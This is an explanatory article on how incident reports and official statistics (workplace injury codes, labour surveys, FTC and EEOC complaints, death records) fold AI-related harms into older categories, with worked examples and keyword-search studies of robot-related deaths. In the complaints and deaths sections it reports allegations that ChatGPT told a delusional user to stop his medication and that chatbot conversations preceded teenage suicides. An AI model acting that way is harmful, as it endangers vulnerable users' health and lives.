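# How Existing Classification Schemes Hide AI Harms in Incident Reports and Official Statistics

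## How an event becomes a category in official records

Governments count harm by sorting it into categories. When a worker breaks an ankle, a patient's insulin pump fails or a saver loses money to a fraudster, someone fills in a form, and a clerk or a computer program gives the case a code from a fixed list. The totals under those codes become the official figures on injuries, medical device failures and crime. Most of the lists are older than the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) into warehouses, hospitals and phone scams. An event in which AI played a part therefore tends to be counted under an older category, such as machinery accident, device malfunction or investment fraud, and the totals don't show that AI was involved.

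People who look up how much harm AI has done will often find a low number. AI may have done little harm, or people may have been harmed without anyone reporting it. The harm may also have been reported but counted under an older category that does not mention AI, which is called absorption here.

Knowing how a record is made helps to tell the three apart. Workplace injuries in the United States are a good example because the system is large and its rules are public. Private employers reported 2.4 million nonfatal injuries and illnesses for 2025, 3% fewer than the year before, according to Insurance Journal's *Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fall 3% in 2025* (2026).

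### One injury, from the warehouse floor to the published table

In a hypothetical warehouse, driverless carts carry shelves to the people who pack orders. Each cart steers using cameras and a machine-learning model that detects people and obstacles. The model fails to detect a worker crouching beside a pallet, and the cart hits her and breaks her ankle.

An injury is recorded only when it meets a reporting trigger, a condition that obliges someone to write it down. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, a handbook chapter on how the agency produces the national figures, lists the main triggers as loss of consciousness, days away from work, restricted work or a job transfer, and medical treatment beyond first aid. Broken bones also count, so the broken ankle qualifies, but a bruise that needed only an ice pack would not. Near misses don't qualify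 either. The same model may have had them all week, and an engineer might find them more informative than the one collision.

The employer must fill in the *Injury and Illness Incident Report* (2004) from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, or an equivalent form within seven days. Four of its questions call for free text: what the employee was doing just before the incident, what happened, what the injury was, and what object or substance directly harmed the employee. The sample answers to the last question are "concrete floor", "chlorine" and "radial arm saw", so a supervisor who follows these examples will write "cart". No question concerns software. The first question covers equipment, but only equipment that the employee was using, and she was not using the cart. OSHA estimates that the whole form takes 22 minutes on average, which is hardly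 enough time for a supervisor to find out whether the model, the brakes or the floor markings were at fault.

The free-text answers make up the narrative, and all later classification depends on it. "Picker kneeling at pallet, hit by cart" and "autonomous cart failed to detect picker" describe the same accident, but a coder can tell only from the second that an autonomous system was involved.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics then collects cases from a sample of about 230,000 establishments and turns the text into codes. Coders must choose from a fixed list of categories, the Occupational Injury and Illness Classification System (OIICS). Each case gets a code for the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, the source (what directly caused the harm) and, if there is one, a secondary source (what contributed). People did all the coding until 2014. By the 2021 and 2022 surveys,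 a machine-learning model was assigning about 92% of the codes, according to the bureau's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*. The bureau trained the model on narratives that already had codes, and it accepts the model's choice when the model's confidence passes a threshold.

A model trained on past coding decisions will probably give a new kind of accident the same code as the past accidents with the most similar descriptions. The bureau faced this problem with its 2020 data, and had people code by hand every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", because such cases were new and numerous. This worked because employers used those words. A similar search for AI terms would miss any narrative that calls an AI-controlled cart just a "cart".

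Several event codes often fit one accident, and a precedence rule decides which one is recorded. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Event or Exposure* (2012), part of the previous edition of the manual, the coder uses the first that applies of violence, transportation incidents, fires and explosions, falls, exposure to harmful substances, contact with objects, and overexertion. If the cart counts as a vehicle, the broken ankle becomes a transportation incident, in the same division as a collision between a truck and a van. If the worker had jumped clear of the cart and fallen off a loading dock, the case would be a fall. Under the CDC's *Coding Selection Rules*, which reproduce that edition's instructions, the source would then be the dock, and the cart would be at most a secondary source.

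Precedence rules lose all kinds of information, and AI is a recent example. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that an explosion that began as a fire was coded only as a fire, even when the explosion was more serious. In the current edition, OIICS 3.0, it moved explosions ahead of fires and added combined codes for falls that involve contact or exposure, but it kept precedence as the main way to choose an event code. The edition also has a new code, "autonomous or robotic system failure", which a coder can enter as the secondary source. The AI's part in the warehouse accident can now be recorded there, but only if the narrative mentions it, the coder regards it as a failure (a cart that worked as its designers intended may not count), and no other contributing factor, such as oil on the floor, is entered instead.

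Last comes aggregation. Each sampled establishment stands for others like it: if the bureau draws 5 out of 100, each carries a weight of 20. For the detailed tables, the Bureau of Labor Statistics rounds estimates to the nearest 10 and withholds any that rest on fewer than 15 cases. A rare code can be correct in every single record and still be missing from the published table. Where the bureau does publish a rate, it divides by working time:

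rate per 100 full-time workers = (cases × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 people work in a year. This denominator measures exposure in hours of human labor, not hours of cart operation. If injuries from carts double, readers cannot tell from the rate whether the carts became more dangerous or the warehouse bought twice as many.

### Why the lists change slowly and always contain an "other"

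Statisticians resist adding codes whenever a new technology arrives, because injury counts are mainly used for comparison with the previous year's. OSHA uses the survey to judge whether its enforcement works, and insurers and makers of safety equipment rely on it too. If the categories changed every year, none of them could tell whether a change in the count came from workplaces or from the new categories. Agencies therefore limit the number of breaks in series, which are points where a new classification makes earlier and later figures not directly comparable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Injury and Illness Classification (OIICS) Manual* dates from 1992, and the bureau has declared two such breaks since, for the data of 2011 and of 2023. Minor updates in between add guidance but don't change the codes. A machine that reached the market in 2012 therefore could not get its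 own code until the 2023 data, eleven years later.

Revising a classification scheme is slow and disruptive even when it goes well. Work on the 2023 edition began in 2018 and drew more than 400 comments. The coding software then had to be retrained on old cases, not all of which could be converted cleanly to the new codes, and the share of codes it could assign fell from about 92% to 81%.

Coders must assign every case to a category, so each list has residual categories such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified" (n.e.c.). In OIICS, a coder uses "unspecified" when the narrative gives too little detail, and n.e.c. when the detail is there but the list has no place for it. An accident with an AI system can end up in either. Fixing the "unspecified" cases requires a better form, while fixing the n.e.c. cases requires a better list. Some cases go to a residual category even though each of their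 parts has a code. Under the CDC rules, if two objects from different divisions of the list both produced an injury and no combined code exists, the source is coded as "Other sources, n.e.c."

Overuse of catch-all categories can ruin a classification. Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, says one reason Australia replaced its earlier lists for workers' compensation claims was the overuse of "dump codes", especially for the agency of the incident (roughly, what set it off). Lists made specifically for AI carry the same risk. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a list of AI methods drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Constantly revising the list would fix this, but data from different years would no longer be comparable.

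*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), the standard work on classification, describes a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to get some kind of work done. An ideal system would follow consistent principles, have categories that never overlap, and cover everything in its field. Bowker and Star had found no working system that met these requirements and doubted that any could. On this view, precedence rules compensate for overlapping categories and residual categories for gaps in the list.

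Bowker and Star argue that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They consider this inescapable and not bad in itself, but dangerous because the people who use a list soon stop noticing that someone chose its categories. For example, they read an English table of causes of death for 1650 as listing 31 deaths by wolf. By 1948 the international list divided deaths from animals into venomous and non-venomous, with separate categories only for dogs and rats. A person killed by a wolf in 1948 would still be counted, but the statistics would not show that the animal was a wolf. Bowker and Star also note that the keepers of a system may know about an anomaly and leave it out because admitting it would cause too much political or bureaucratic trouble. The lack of a category for an AI harm is therefore weak evidence that the officials in charge think the harm unimportant.

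### Unreported, absorbed, or never an event

Non-reporting and absorption can both leave the same blank in a table, but non-reporting lowers the total, while absorption moves cases to another row without changing the total. Non-reporting affects the injury survey whether or not AI is involved. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics matched its data against workers' compensation records in several states, the results pointed to an undercount, and interviews suggested that many employers misunderstood the recording rules. A new AI code would not fix that. Absorbed cases can in principle be recovered because the records exist and their narratives can be reread, as researchers have done for deaths that involved robots.

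Some harms never appear as a single event that someone could report. A screening program scores an applicant low, and she never learns that she could have had an interview. A diagnostic model misses slightly more tumors than radiologists did before it, but each miss looks ordinary, and the difference shows only in the rate across thousands of patients. Sidhu and colleagues list, among other open problems, how to count the harm when one model's failures are spread over many people. Injury statistics have long had a similar problem with cancers caused by workplace chemicals. The bureau believes its survey undercounts them because they appear so long after exposure that it is hard to connect them to the job.

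Even a complete record leaves open what "AI harm" means. A broad definition requires only that AI was involved, meaning that it was present or in use in the event, whether or not it caused the harm. A stricter one requires that AI contributed causally, meaning that the harm would have been absent or smaller without it. Existing definitions differ on this. As Sidhu and colleagues show, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, includes events where an AI system "is implicated". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires that the system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" the harm.

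Suppose a worker trips over an AI-steered cart parked in its proper place. AI was involved, but an ordinary cart would have caused the same injury. Now suppose scheduling software sets an unsafe pace and a worker strains their back. The injury is recorded as overexertion, though AI may well have contributed without anyone at the scene seeing it. Involvement is much easier to record than contribution, but it becomes less informative as AI spreads. Once every cart uses AI to steer, a count of cart injuries involving AI will include every cart injury.

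One argument for keeping the old categories is that they still count the harm. If AI-guided carts hurt more people than the forklifts they replaced, injuries from vehicles in warehouses should rise, and a safety inspector can act on the rise before anyone has determined what the software did. A surgeon or an insurer needs to know what the injury was. Codes also depend on what people report. The Bureau of Labor Statistics merged its codes for powered and non-powered tools in the latest edition because that distinction was often unknown. If employers' reports often leave it unclear whether a drill had a motor, the kind of software in a cart may be unknown even more often. Still, a regulator can't tell from the injury alone whether to order better brakes, wider aisles or a different model, and needs the detail that the old categories leave out.

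### What an imperfect tag would count

A common compromise is to keep the old categories and add a tag that records whether AI was involved. The tag can be missing from records that involve AI or present on records that don't. Its sensitivity is the share of AI-involved records that carry it, and its false-positive rate is the share of records without AI that carry it.

Take 1,000,000 records, of which 3% involve AI, and a tag with a sensitivity of 40% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

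| | Tagged | Not tagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI involved | 12,000 | 18,000 | 30,000 |
| AI not involved | 9,700 | 960,300 | 970,000 |
| Total | 21,700 | 978,300 | 1,000,000 |

The published figure would be 21,700, about 28% below the true count of 30,000. The error looks tolerable only because 9,700 false cases partly offset the 18,000 missed ones. Only about 55% of the tagged records would involve AI. Even a small false-positive rate produces that many false cases because records without AI outnumber those with it by 32 to 1.

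The same tag can also overcount or undercount, depending on how common AI involvement is. If AI were involved in only 0.3% of the records, or 3,000, the tag would correctly mark 1,200 of them and falsely mark 9,970 others, for a total of 11,170. With these error rates, the tag overcounts when true involvement is below about 1.6% and undercounts when it is above that. If AI involvement grows over time, an early count could be several times too high and a later count from the same form too low.

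Trends are just as unreliable. If training or news coverage raises the sensitivity from 40% to 60% while nothing changes in the warehouses, the tag will mark 27,700 records, a 28% rise due entirely to better reporting. An analyst can estimate both error rates by checking a sample of records by hand and then correct for them, but cannot do so from the raw count alone.

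## What official forms and code lists can say about AI

Anyone can find out what a recording system can record by reading its form and manual and looking for where a given event would go. If neither has a box, code or question for AI, the published totals cannot show AI's involvement, however common it is. Reading the form and manual cannot show how common it is either.

### Job loss

The United States counts job losses in several ways, and one of its programs used to have a code for automation. To see how they differ, suppose an insurer that employs 40 claims clerks and uses six more from a temp agency buys a language model to read claims and draft decisions. Over the next year, it dismisses 12 of its clerks. Four more quit because the remaining work is dull, three retire early, the temp agency reassigns its six clerks, and the insurer drops a plan to hire eight trainees.

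Every month a sample of employers reports to the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) how many people left the payroll through quits, layoffs and discharges, or other separations. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Definitions*, last modified in May 2026, layoffs and discharges include people whose positions the employer eliminated. The 12 dismissed clerks therefore count as layoffs and discharges, together with people fired for misconduct and seasonal workers let go at the end of the season. The four who walked out are quits. The early retirements are other separations, along with deaths and transfers. The temp agency reports on its own staff, and has no separation to report if it keeps the six on its payroll. The same software led to separations of all three types, but none of the types distinguishes it from other causes.

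The monthly unemployment rate comes from a different source, the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* sorts unemployed people into four groups by "reason" for unemployment: job losers, job leavers, reentrants and new entrants. These groups describe where the person was before the search began and record very little about what happened to the job. A dismissed clerk who looks for work is a permanent job loser. A young woman who would have become a trainee is a new entrant, unless she once had a summer job and then spent time outside the labor force, which makes her a reentrant. If she stops looking for four weeks, she is no longer officially unemployed. She may then count as a discouraged worker, for instance if she believes she wouldn't qualify for any job.

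The number of unemployed new entrants rose from 734,000 in May 2025 to 818,000 in May 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-11. Unemployed people by reason for unemployment*. The number of permanent job losers hardly changed, from 1,913,000 to 1,927,000. We would expect roughly this pattern if AI were making firms hire fewer beginners, but slower hiring for any other reason, or a larger number of school leavers, could also produce it. The new-entrant figure also fluctuates, and was 714,000 in March.

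The nearest thing to a question about why a job ended is in a supplement on displaced workers, conducted every second January. None of the six possible answers mentions technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) contains the latest results and the questions. The bureau counts people as displaced if their plant or company closed or moved, there was insufficient work, or their position or shift was abolished. It leaves out those who answer that a seasonal job ended, that their own business failed, or that there was "some other reason".

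A dismissed clerk would probably choose "position or shift abolished", though one who had seen fewer claims to process might well say "insufficient work". The answer "a computer does it now" is harder for the interviewer to classify. If the interviewer records it as "some other reason", the clerk isn't counted as displaced and isn't asked about the industry, occupation or pay of the lost job. A freelance illustrator who loses her clients to an image generator isn't counted either, because the count excludes the self-employed.

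Most of the recent growth in job displacement came from abolished positions. Among workers who had held their jobs for at least three years, employers abolished the positions of 1,477,000 between 2023 and 2025, or 44.4% of all those displaced. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024) gives a figure of 967,000, or 37.5%, for 2021 to 2023. The difference of 510,000 is about two-thirds of the whole increase in displacement. These figures don't show how many positions were abolished because of AI, since workers give the same answer whether they lost their jobs to software, a merger or a budget cut. The industry figures don't settle the question either. Displacement from professional and technical services rose from 268,000 to 389,000, which would be consistent with an effect of AI, but manufacturing had a larger increase, of 215,000, and the number in the information industry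 was flat.

#### The program that had a code for automation

Until 2013, the Mass Layoff Statistics program asked employers directly why they had laid off workers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Extended Mass Layoffs* (2013), a state agency contacted an employer about a month after workers had filed 50 or more new unemployment insurance claims against it within five weeks. The agency checked that the layoff had lasted more than 30 days and asked for the reason. The insurer's 12 dismissals would have been too few to prompt this contact.

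The code list had 26 reasons, from bankruptcy to extreme weather, and one of them was "Automation/technological advances". Employers almost never gave it. In the first quarter of 2012, it accounted for 3 of 1,294 layoffs and 626 of the 246,956 workers who lost their jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 2. Reason for layoff*. In the last quarter of that year, it accounted for 3 of 2,123 layoffs. Employers refused to give a reason or did not know it in 216 of the first-quarter layoffs, 72 times as many as they attributed to automation.

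Automation may have caused very few mass layoffs in 2012. It may also have led to cuts too small to count as mass layoffs, or to layoffs recorded under other reasons. The counts for the main groups of reasons add up exactly to the total, so each layoff appeared under only one. An employer that had installed new software and closed an office could truthfully have cited "reorganization or restructuring" (60 layoffs that quarter) or cost cutting (53).

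The same program provides some evidence that this kind of absorption happened, though for offshoring and outsourcing rather than automation. In 2004 the bureau stopped treating relocation as a reason for a layoff. Instead, for every layoff that was not seasonal or due to a vacation period, interviewers asked separately whether the company was moving work to another place or another firm. In the first quarter of 2013, employers answered yes in 21 cases, and in 9 of them they had given organizational changes as the reason for the layoff. A reader who saw only the list of reasons would have taken those nine for ordinary reorganizations.

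Even the separate questions captured only what employers knew about and chose to report. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) compares two figures. From 2004 to 2011, employers in the program attributed about 11,000 layoffs a year to work moving abroad. Later research, using trade patterns by industry, linked imports from China to the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year. The figures measure different things, since a factory can lose its orders to a Chinese competitor without moving any work to China. AI can cause layoffs in the same indirect way. If a rival uses AI to undercut the insurer, the insurer may lay people off and truthfully report slack demand as the reason. The report adds that employers may exaggerate AI's part to look innovative, or play it down to avoid opposition from their staff.

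Mass Layoff Statistics ended because of budget cuts, not the quality of its codes. Across-the-board federal spending cuts in March 2013 forced the Bureau of Labor Statistics to save more than $30 million by September, and it eliminated the program along with its measures of "green jobs". The program had been interrupted before, and its funding was reinstated in 1994, according to an earlier bureau handbook. After the 2013 cuts, the federal government stopped asking employers about automation in mass layoffs, nearly a decade before ChatGPT appeared.

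#### Jobs that never existed

The eight trainees the insurer never hired are still uncounted. They never joined the payroll, so payroll records cannot show them leaving. They have no lost job to report to an interviewer and no employer against whom to claim unemployment insurance. JOLTS counts vacancies, but only if a specific position has work available, could start within 30 days and is being actively recruited for from outside. A hiring plan dropped in a budget meeting may not meet any of these conditions, and if the insurer never advertised the posts, JOLTS would not count them as openings.

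All that remains is fewer hires than there would otherwise have been. JOLTS publishes hires by industry but not by occupation, and it has a modest sample of about 21,000 establishments, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) reports that only 7,000 to 8,000 of them complete the survey in a given month. Sources that do include occupations are slow to add new ones. "Data scientist" entered the federal occupation list in 2018, and until then data scientists were counted under "Mathematical Occupations - All Other". The next edition of the list is due in 2028.

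This gap may be the most important one in the employment figures. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that the economist Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center testified at a Senate hearing in July 2026 that data on young workers in the most exposed fields were "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs". She added that some of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative models came out. If she is right about hiring, an AI code for layoffs would miss most of the effect even if every employer used it honestly.

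New questions are planned or proposed, but they mostly concern the use of AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to add some to its American Time Use Survey for two years from January 2027, FedScoop reported. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes three monthly questions for the Current Population Survey: whether people used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether the employer provided it. A clerk who lost her job to the insurer's model could truthfully answer no to the first question and not be asked the other two. Beech (2026) concludes in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that, for now, the federal sources cannot show conclusively whether AI is driving changes in the labor market.

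### Complaints

A complaint has a much lower trigger than a mass layoff because it only takes one person upset enough to file it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) keeps consumers' reports in a database called the Consumer Sentinel Network, which police and regulators search for patterns. It received 6.5 million reports in 2024 and sorted them into 29 top categories, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025). There are categories for funeral services and for magazines and books, but none for AI. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025) says the agency updated its categories in October 2024, almost two years after the release of ChatGPT, so the list's age doesn't explain the omission.

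In March 2025 a woman in Utah complained to the FTC that ChatGPT was telling her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his prescribed medication. She had paid nothing and wanted the advice to stop. Gizmodo obtained her complaint and several others through a freedom of information request and published them in *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. The complaint could fit several categories in the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Subcategories* (2024). The entry for computer equipment and software covers the quality of "software programs", so it fits on a literal reading, but it would group the son's breakdown with complaints about faulty equipment. Other candidates are internet services, health care and the residual category, "Other Misc.", which took 7% of all reports in 2024, or about 450,000. Gizmodo published the complaints without their codes, so it is unclear which category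 the FTC chose.

The FTC found 93 complaints about ChatGPT from roughly a year. At 2024 volumes that is one report in 70,000, and a separate category for them would be smaller than the smallest on the published list (funeral services, with 1,233). It would also combine very different problems. Some people could not cancel a subscription, others had lost money to fake ChatGPT sites that may not have used AI, and one person reported burning skin after following ChatGPT's instructions for cleaning a washing machine. All the complaints are unverified, and Gizmodo could not check them because the FTC had redacted them.

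Someone can at least find these reports by searching for the product's name, but most fraud that uses AI leaves no product name to search for. A parent who sends money after hearing a clone of their daughter's voice will report a call from someone pretending to be her. That report fits the FTC's imposter scam category, which explicitly includes a fake "relative in distress" and had 845,806 reports and $2.95 billion in losses in 2024. A fake video of a celebrity recommending a cryptocurrency would go under investment scams, which had $5.7 billion in losses. Adding a category for AI would not help much, because the victim often cannot know whether the voice was synthetic.

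The FTC records some details alongside the category, such as how the fraudster made contact and how the victim paid, so the database has room for more than one kind of label. Twice a year, the FTC purges reports more than five years old, so researchers can reread old narratives for signs of AI only before they are deleted.

Complaints about banks and lenders can also go to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), where the consumer picks a financial product and an issue from menus, then describes what happened in free text. Someone stuck in a loop with a bank's chatbot while disputing a charge would choose "credit card" and a problem with a purchase on the statement. Someone turned down by a scoring model would choose "credit card" and a denied application. Both would be choosing accurately, but the menu choices wouldn't show that software was involved. When the CFPB wrote about banks'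 chatbots in 2023, it drew on customers' own words.

A hiring algorithm is harder to complain about, because the applicant usually sees only the rejection. An applicant who suspects discrimination can file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The applicant names a basis, such as race, sex, age or disability, and the commission also records an issue, such as hiring, promotion or discharge. The list of issues includes "Testing", which might cover an automated assessment but would also cover a typing test, so the code alone would not show whether an algorithm was involved.

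Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers' sites that ran on Workday software and got none of them. He filed a charge with the EEOC and later sued, claiming that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies it. In the commission's terms, this is a hiring complaint on three bases, as the law requires, because discrimination is illegal whether it comes from a manager or a model. The algorithm is mentioned in the written particulars, which are much harder for outsiders to get than the FTC's complaints because federal law keeps charges confidential unless they lead to a lawsuit, as Mobley's did.

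### Deaths

Families have sued AI companies over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. One suit concerns Adam Raine, a teenager who had used ChatGPT. PolitiFact reported that OpenAI called his death a tragedy but denied responsibility, saying he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use. A parent sued Character Technologies over the death of a 14-year-old, and that company has also denied the allegations.

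A medical examiner or coroner records such a death on a certificate, marking the manner of death as suicide and briefly describing how the injury occurred. Coders then classify the death using the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), the edition used in American death statistics. Its codes for intentional self-harm differ only by method. If the investigators cannot tell whether the person meant to die, the death goes to a separate block of codes for undetermined intent. The certificate can also list contributing conditions such as depression, which has a code and would appear in the data, but there is no code for a conversation. The self-harm codes also do not identify other possible influences, such as a cruel classmate or an eviction, and the code for a death would not change even if a court one day found a company liable for it.

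In the United States, the National Violent Death Reporting System, which the CDC runs with the states, records the circumstances of violent deaths. Its staff read the death certificate, the coroner's or medical examiner's report and the police report, then code the circumstances and write a short narrative. The long-standing circumstance codes include mental illness, trouble with a partner, trouble at school and the loss of a job. Another records whether the person had disclosed suicidal thoughts to another person in the month before death. A teenager who had told only a chatbot would not clearly meet that definition, although an investigator would surely want to know about the disclosure.

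Investigators can mention the chatbot in the narrative, but only if someone has unlocked the phone, read the conversations and thought them worth including. An investigator who finds a history of depression and a recent breakup has enough to complete the file and may not look further.

Coroners in England and Wales have more freedom because they can write their conclusions in their own words. In 2022 a coroner found that Molly Russell, who was 14, had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. A coroner could write the same about a chatbot, and could send the company a public report on how to prevent further deaths. The national figures would still record such a death only under a code for self-harm.

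The table shows where an AI-involved event would go in each of these systems.

| System | Reporting trigger | Category that receives the event | AI field |
|---|---|---|---|
| JOLTS | An employee leaves a sampled employer's payroll | Quit, layoff or discharge, or other separation | None |
| Current Population Survey | A sampled person is out of work and looking, or awaiting recall | Job loser, job leaver, reentrant or new entrant | None |
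| Displaced Worker Supplement | A sampled person lost or left a job in the past three calendar years | Usually "position or shift abolished" | None |
| Mass Layoff Statistics (ended 2013) | 50 claims against one employer in five weeks, with layoffs of more than 30 days | Automation, reorganization, cost cutting or slack work | A code for automation, none for AI |
| FTC Consumer Sentinel | A consumer files a report | Imposter scam, investment, software or "Other Misc." | None |
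| CFPB complaints | A consumer files a complaint | The financial product and the issue | None |
| EEOC charges | A worker or applicant files a charge | A basis such as age, and an issue such as hiring | None |
| Death certificate and ICD-10 | A death | Intentional self-harm, by method | None |
| National Violent Death Reporting System | A suicide or other violent death | Suicide, with coded circumstances | None, but the narrative can mention it |

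## Re-reading the written accounts behind workplace deaths and medical device reports

Most official forms have no field for AI, but many leave room for a few sentences about what happened. If someone wrote "robot" or "algorithm" there, a researcher can find the case years later, whatever code it received. Statisticians search the text of death certificates for the names of drugs. Researchers have searched American records of fatal accidents, injury claims and faulty medical devices for machines that have no code of their own. Rereading these accounts is the most direct test of absorption because it shows which categories the cases ended up in, but it can recover only what someone noticed and wrote down.

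### Deaths involving robots

CDC (1985) published an account of a worker killed by an industrial robot. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research institute, then knew of no earlier documented case in the United States. However, *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) dates the first such death to 1979, when a robot arm that fetched parts struck a worker at a car plant. The robot kept working, and no one found the victim for half an hour.

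Larry Layne, a NIOSH researcher, wanted a count of all such deaths since 1992, the first year of the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics runs with the states. Census staff gather death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and official investigations, and usually need two documents to confirm that a death was work-related. The bureau then assigns codes based on a written narrative. These records are much better than the forms supervisors fill in for nonfatal injuries.

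Even so, no code for the source of an injury was specific to robots. Surgical robots, for instance, shared the code "Medical, surgical, x-ray machinery and equipment, n.e.c." with many other devices. Layne therefore searched the narratives for "robot", "cobot" (a robot built to work beside people), "autonomous", "driverless", "self-driven", "laser guided", "bionic", "exoskeleton", and the abbreviations AGV and LGV, for autonomous and laser guided vehicles. Layne also searched for "lifting arm" where it appeared with a term such as "die cast" or "palletizer". The census strips brand names from its narratives, so Layne could not search for those.

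Layne then read each narrative that the search had found. A death counted if a robot was involved in the incident, even if something else was the immediate cause, as when a robot arm knocks a worker into another machine. It did not count if "robot" appeared only in a description of the victim's usual duties. After this check, 41 deaths in 26 years remained, with these sources of injury:

| Source of injury | Robot-related deaths, 1992–2017 |
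|---|---|
| Metal, woodworking and special material machinery | 13 |
| Product assembly machinery, n.e.c. | 9 |
| Other machinery | 7 |
| Vehicles | 7 |
| All other sources | 5 |
| Total | 41 |

An older edition of the code list applied to deaths before 2011. Layne recoded those cases to match the later ones, so their categories are partly Layne's own work. The codes are all correct, since a robot that assembles products is product assembly machinery and a driverless forklift is a vehicle. But anyone reading the published tables would have seen 29 deaths from machinery and seven from vehicles, with nothing to connect them.

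The narratives also contained details that the codes had lost. Workers were doing maintenance on the robot in 24 of the 41 cases, often clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor. The event code for being caught in running machinery during maintenance or cleaning applied to only 11 deaths, and another 14 were in the residual category beside it. Knowing that a worker was doing maintenance may be more useful to a safety engineer than knowing that a robot was involved, because cutting the power before anyone reaches in is a known remedy.

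Few of these deaths would count as AI harms. Most seem to have involved traditional industrial robots, and 34 of the 41 robots were stationary. But robots are an easy test of absorption because they are large and visible, and most people call them robots. The word "robot" appeared in 36 of the 41 narratives, so all the other keywords together added only five deaths. Witnesses can't see a model that sets the pace of a conveyor belt, so they are less likely to mention it.

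### Why an earlier count found 61

NIOSH (2017) had already reported a higher figure of 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015 when it announced a new robotics research center. Its researchers had used the same census, according to ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017). Layne covered two more years but found 20 fewer deaths, so at least 20 of the earlier 61, about a third, must be missing from the later count.

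The two counts, made by one institute from one set of records, differ by about half of the smaller number, and the reason is unclear. The announcement gave no method, and Layne's article does not discuss the earlier figure. The most likely explanation is a stricter check or a narrower idea of what a robot is. Layne calls the lack of a clear definition a main difficulty, and NIOSH staff have at times used the word broadly. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, a post on the institute's blog by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, includes demolition machines that a worker steers with a remote control worn at the waist. The earlier researchers may also have used different keywords or counted some narratives without reading them closely.

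Both counts are tiny compared with the total. The United States recorded 5,070 fatal work injuries in 2024, according to Manufacturing Dive, while Layne's count averages fewer than two a year.

The count also hardly changed over time. Layne found seven deaths in the first six years and then nine, nine, seven and nine in the five-year periods that followed. Over roughly the same time, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Robots may have become much safer, but the narratives also became more detailed. Only 10 of 19 narratives from 1992 to 2004 gave the type of robot, compared with 20 of 22 from 2005 to 2017, partly because the text field was enlarged in 2011. The search may therefore have missed more of the early deaths, in which case the true number fell. Nobody knows how many Americans worked near robots each year, so a death rate can't be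 calculated.

### How well a keyword search works

Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searching the short narratives in claims to the state's insurance system. They added the search terms "manipulator", "effector" and "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot), which Layne had suggested might have turned up more cases. They also added "drone", "mechanical arm", "automat" and misspellings such as "robto" and "autonomuos".

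The search produced 2,399 claims. Three reviewers read each one and rated it on a five-point scale from definitely robot-related to definitely not, then discussed the uncertain cases. They kept 1,076, or 44.9%. Without this reading, more than half of the count would have been wrong, because search terms such as "automat" also match unrelated things like automatic doors.

OSHA's accident records have the same problem. The *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "Robot" include a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024, but also a 2023 case titled "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes". Titles are no better a guide to which cases belong on the list. Another entry is called "Employee Is Killed When Head Is Crushed Between Die", and only the longer record could show what a robot had to do with the death.

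The 44.9% is the share of keyword hits that were correct. The search's sensitivity, the share of all robot-related claims that it found, is unknown because nobody read the claims without a keyword. Reading a random sample of those would give an estimate, but for rare events the sample has to be very large. If a million claims contained no keyword and 500 of them involved a robot, a researcher who read 2,000 at random could expect to find one. So researchers doing this kind of study usually report how many false hits they removed and can only guess how many cases they missed. Suresh and colleagues believe theirs is an undercount. Some robots probably went by other names, the largest employers often insure themselves and so are not in the data, and some workers never file a claim for fear of retaliation.

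The narratives were one to three sentences long and often had too little detail to explain what had happened. In 55% of the confirmed claims, reviewers could not tell whether the robot was inside a safety cage, and in a third they could not tell whether it was switched on. This makes it very hard to judge whether the robot helped cause the injury. The study counted claims that involved a robot, whether or not the robot caused the injury. It includes a worker who strained their back lifting a robot part, and overexertion makes up about a fifth of the claims.

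Claims fell by 51% over the twenty years. The Ohio team suggests that better safety standards may have helped. This is plausible, but the team lacked reliable employee numbers and could not calculate rates. A fall in the number of people working near robots would also have reduced claims.

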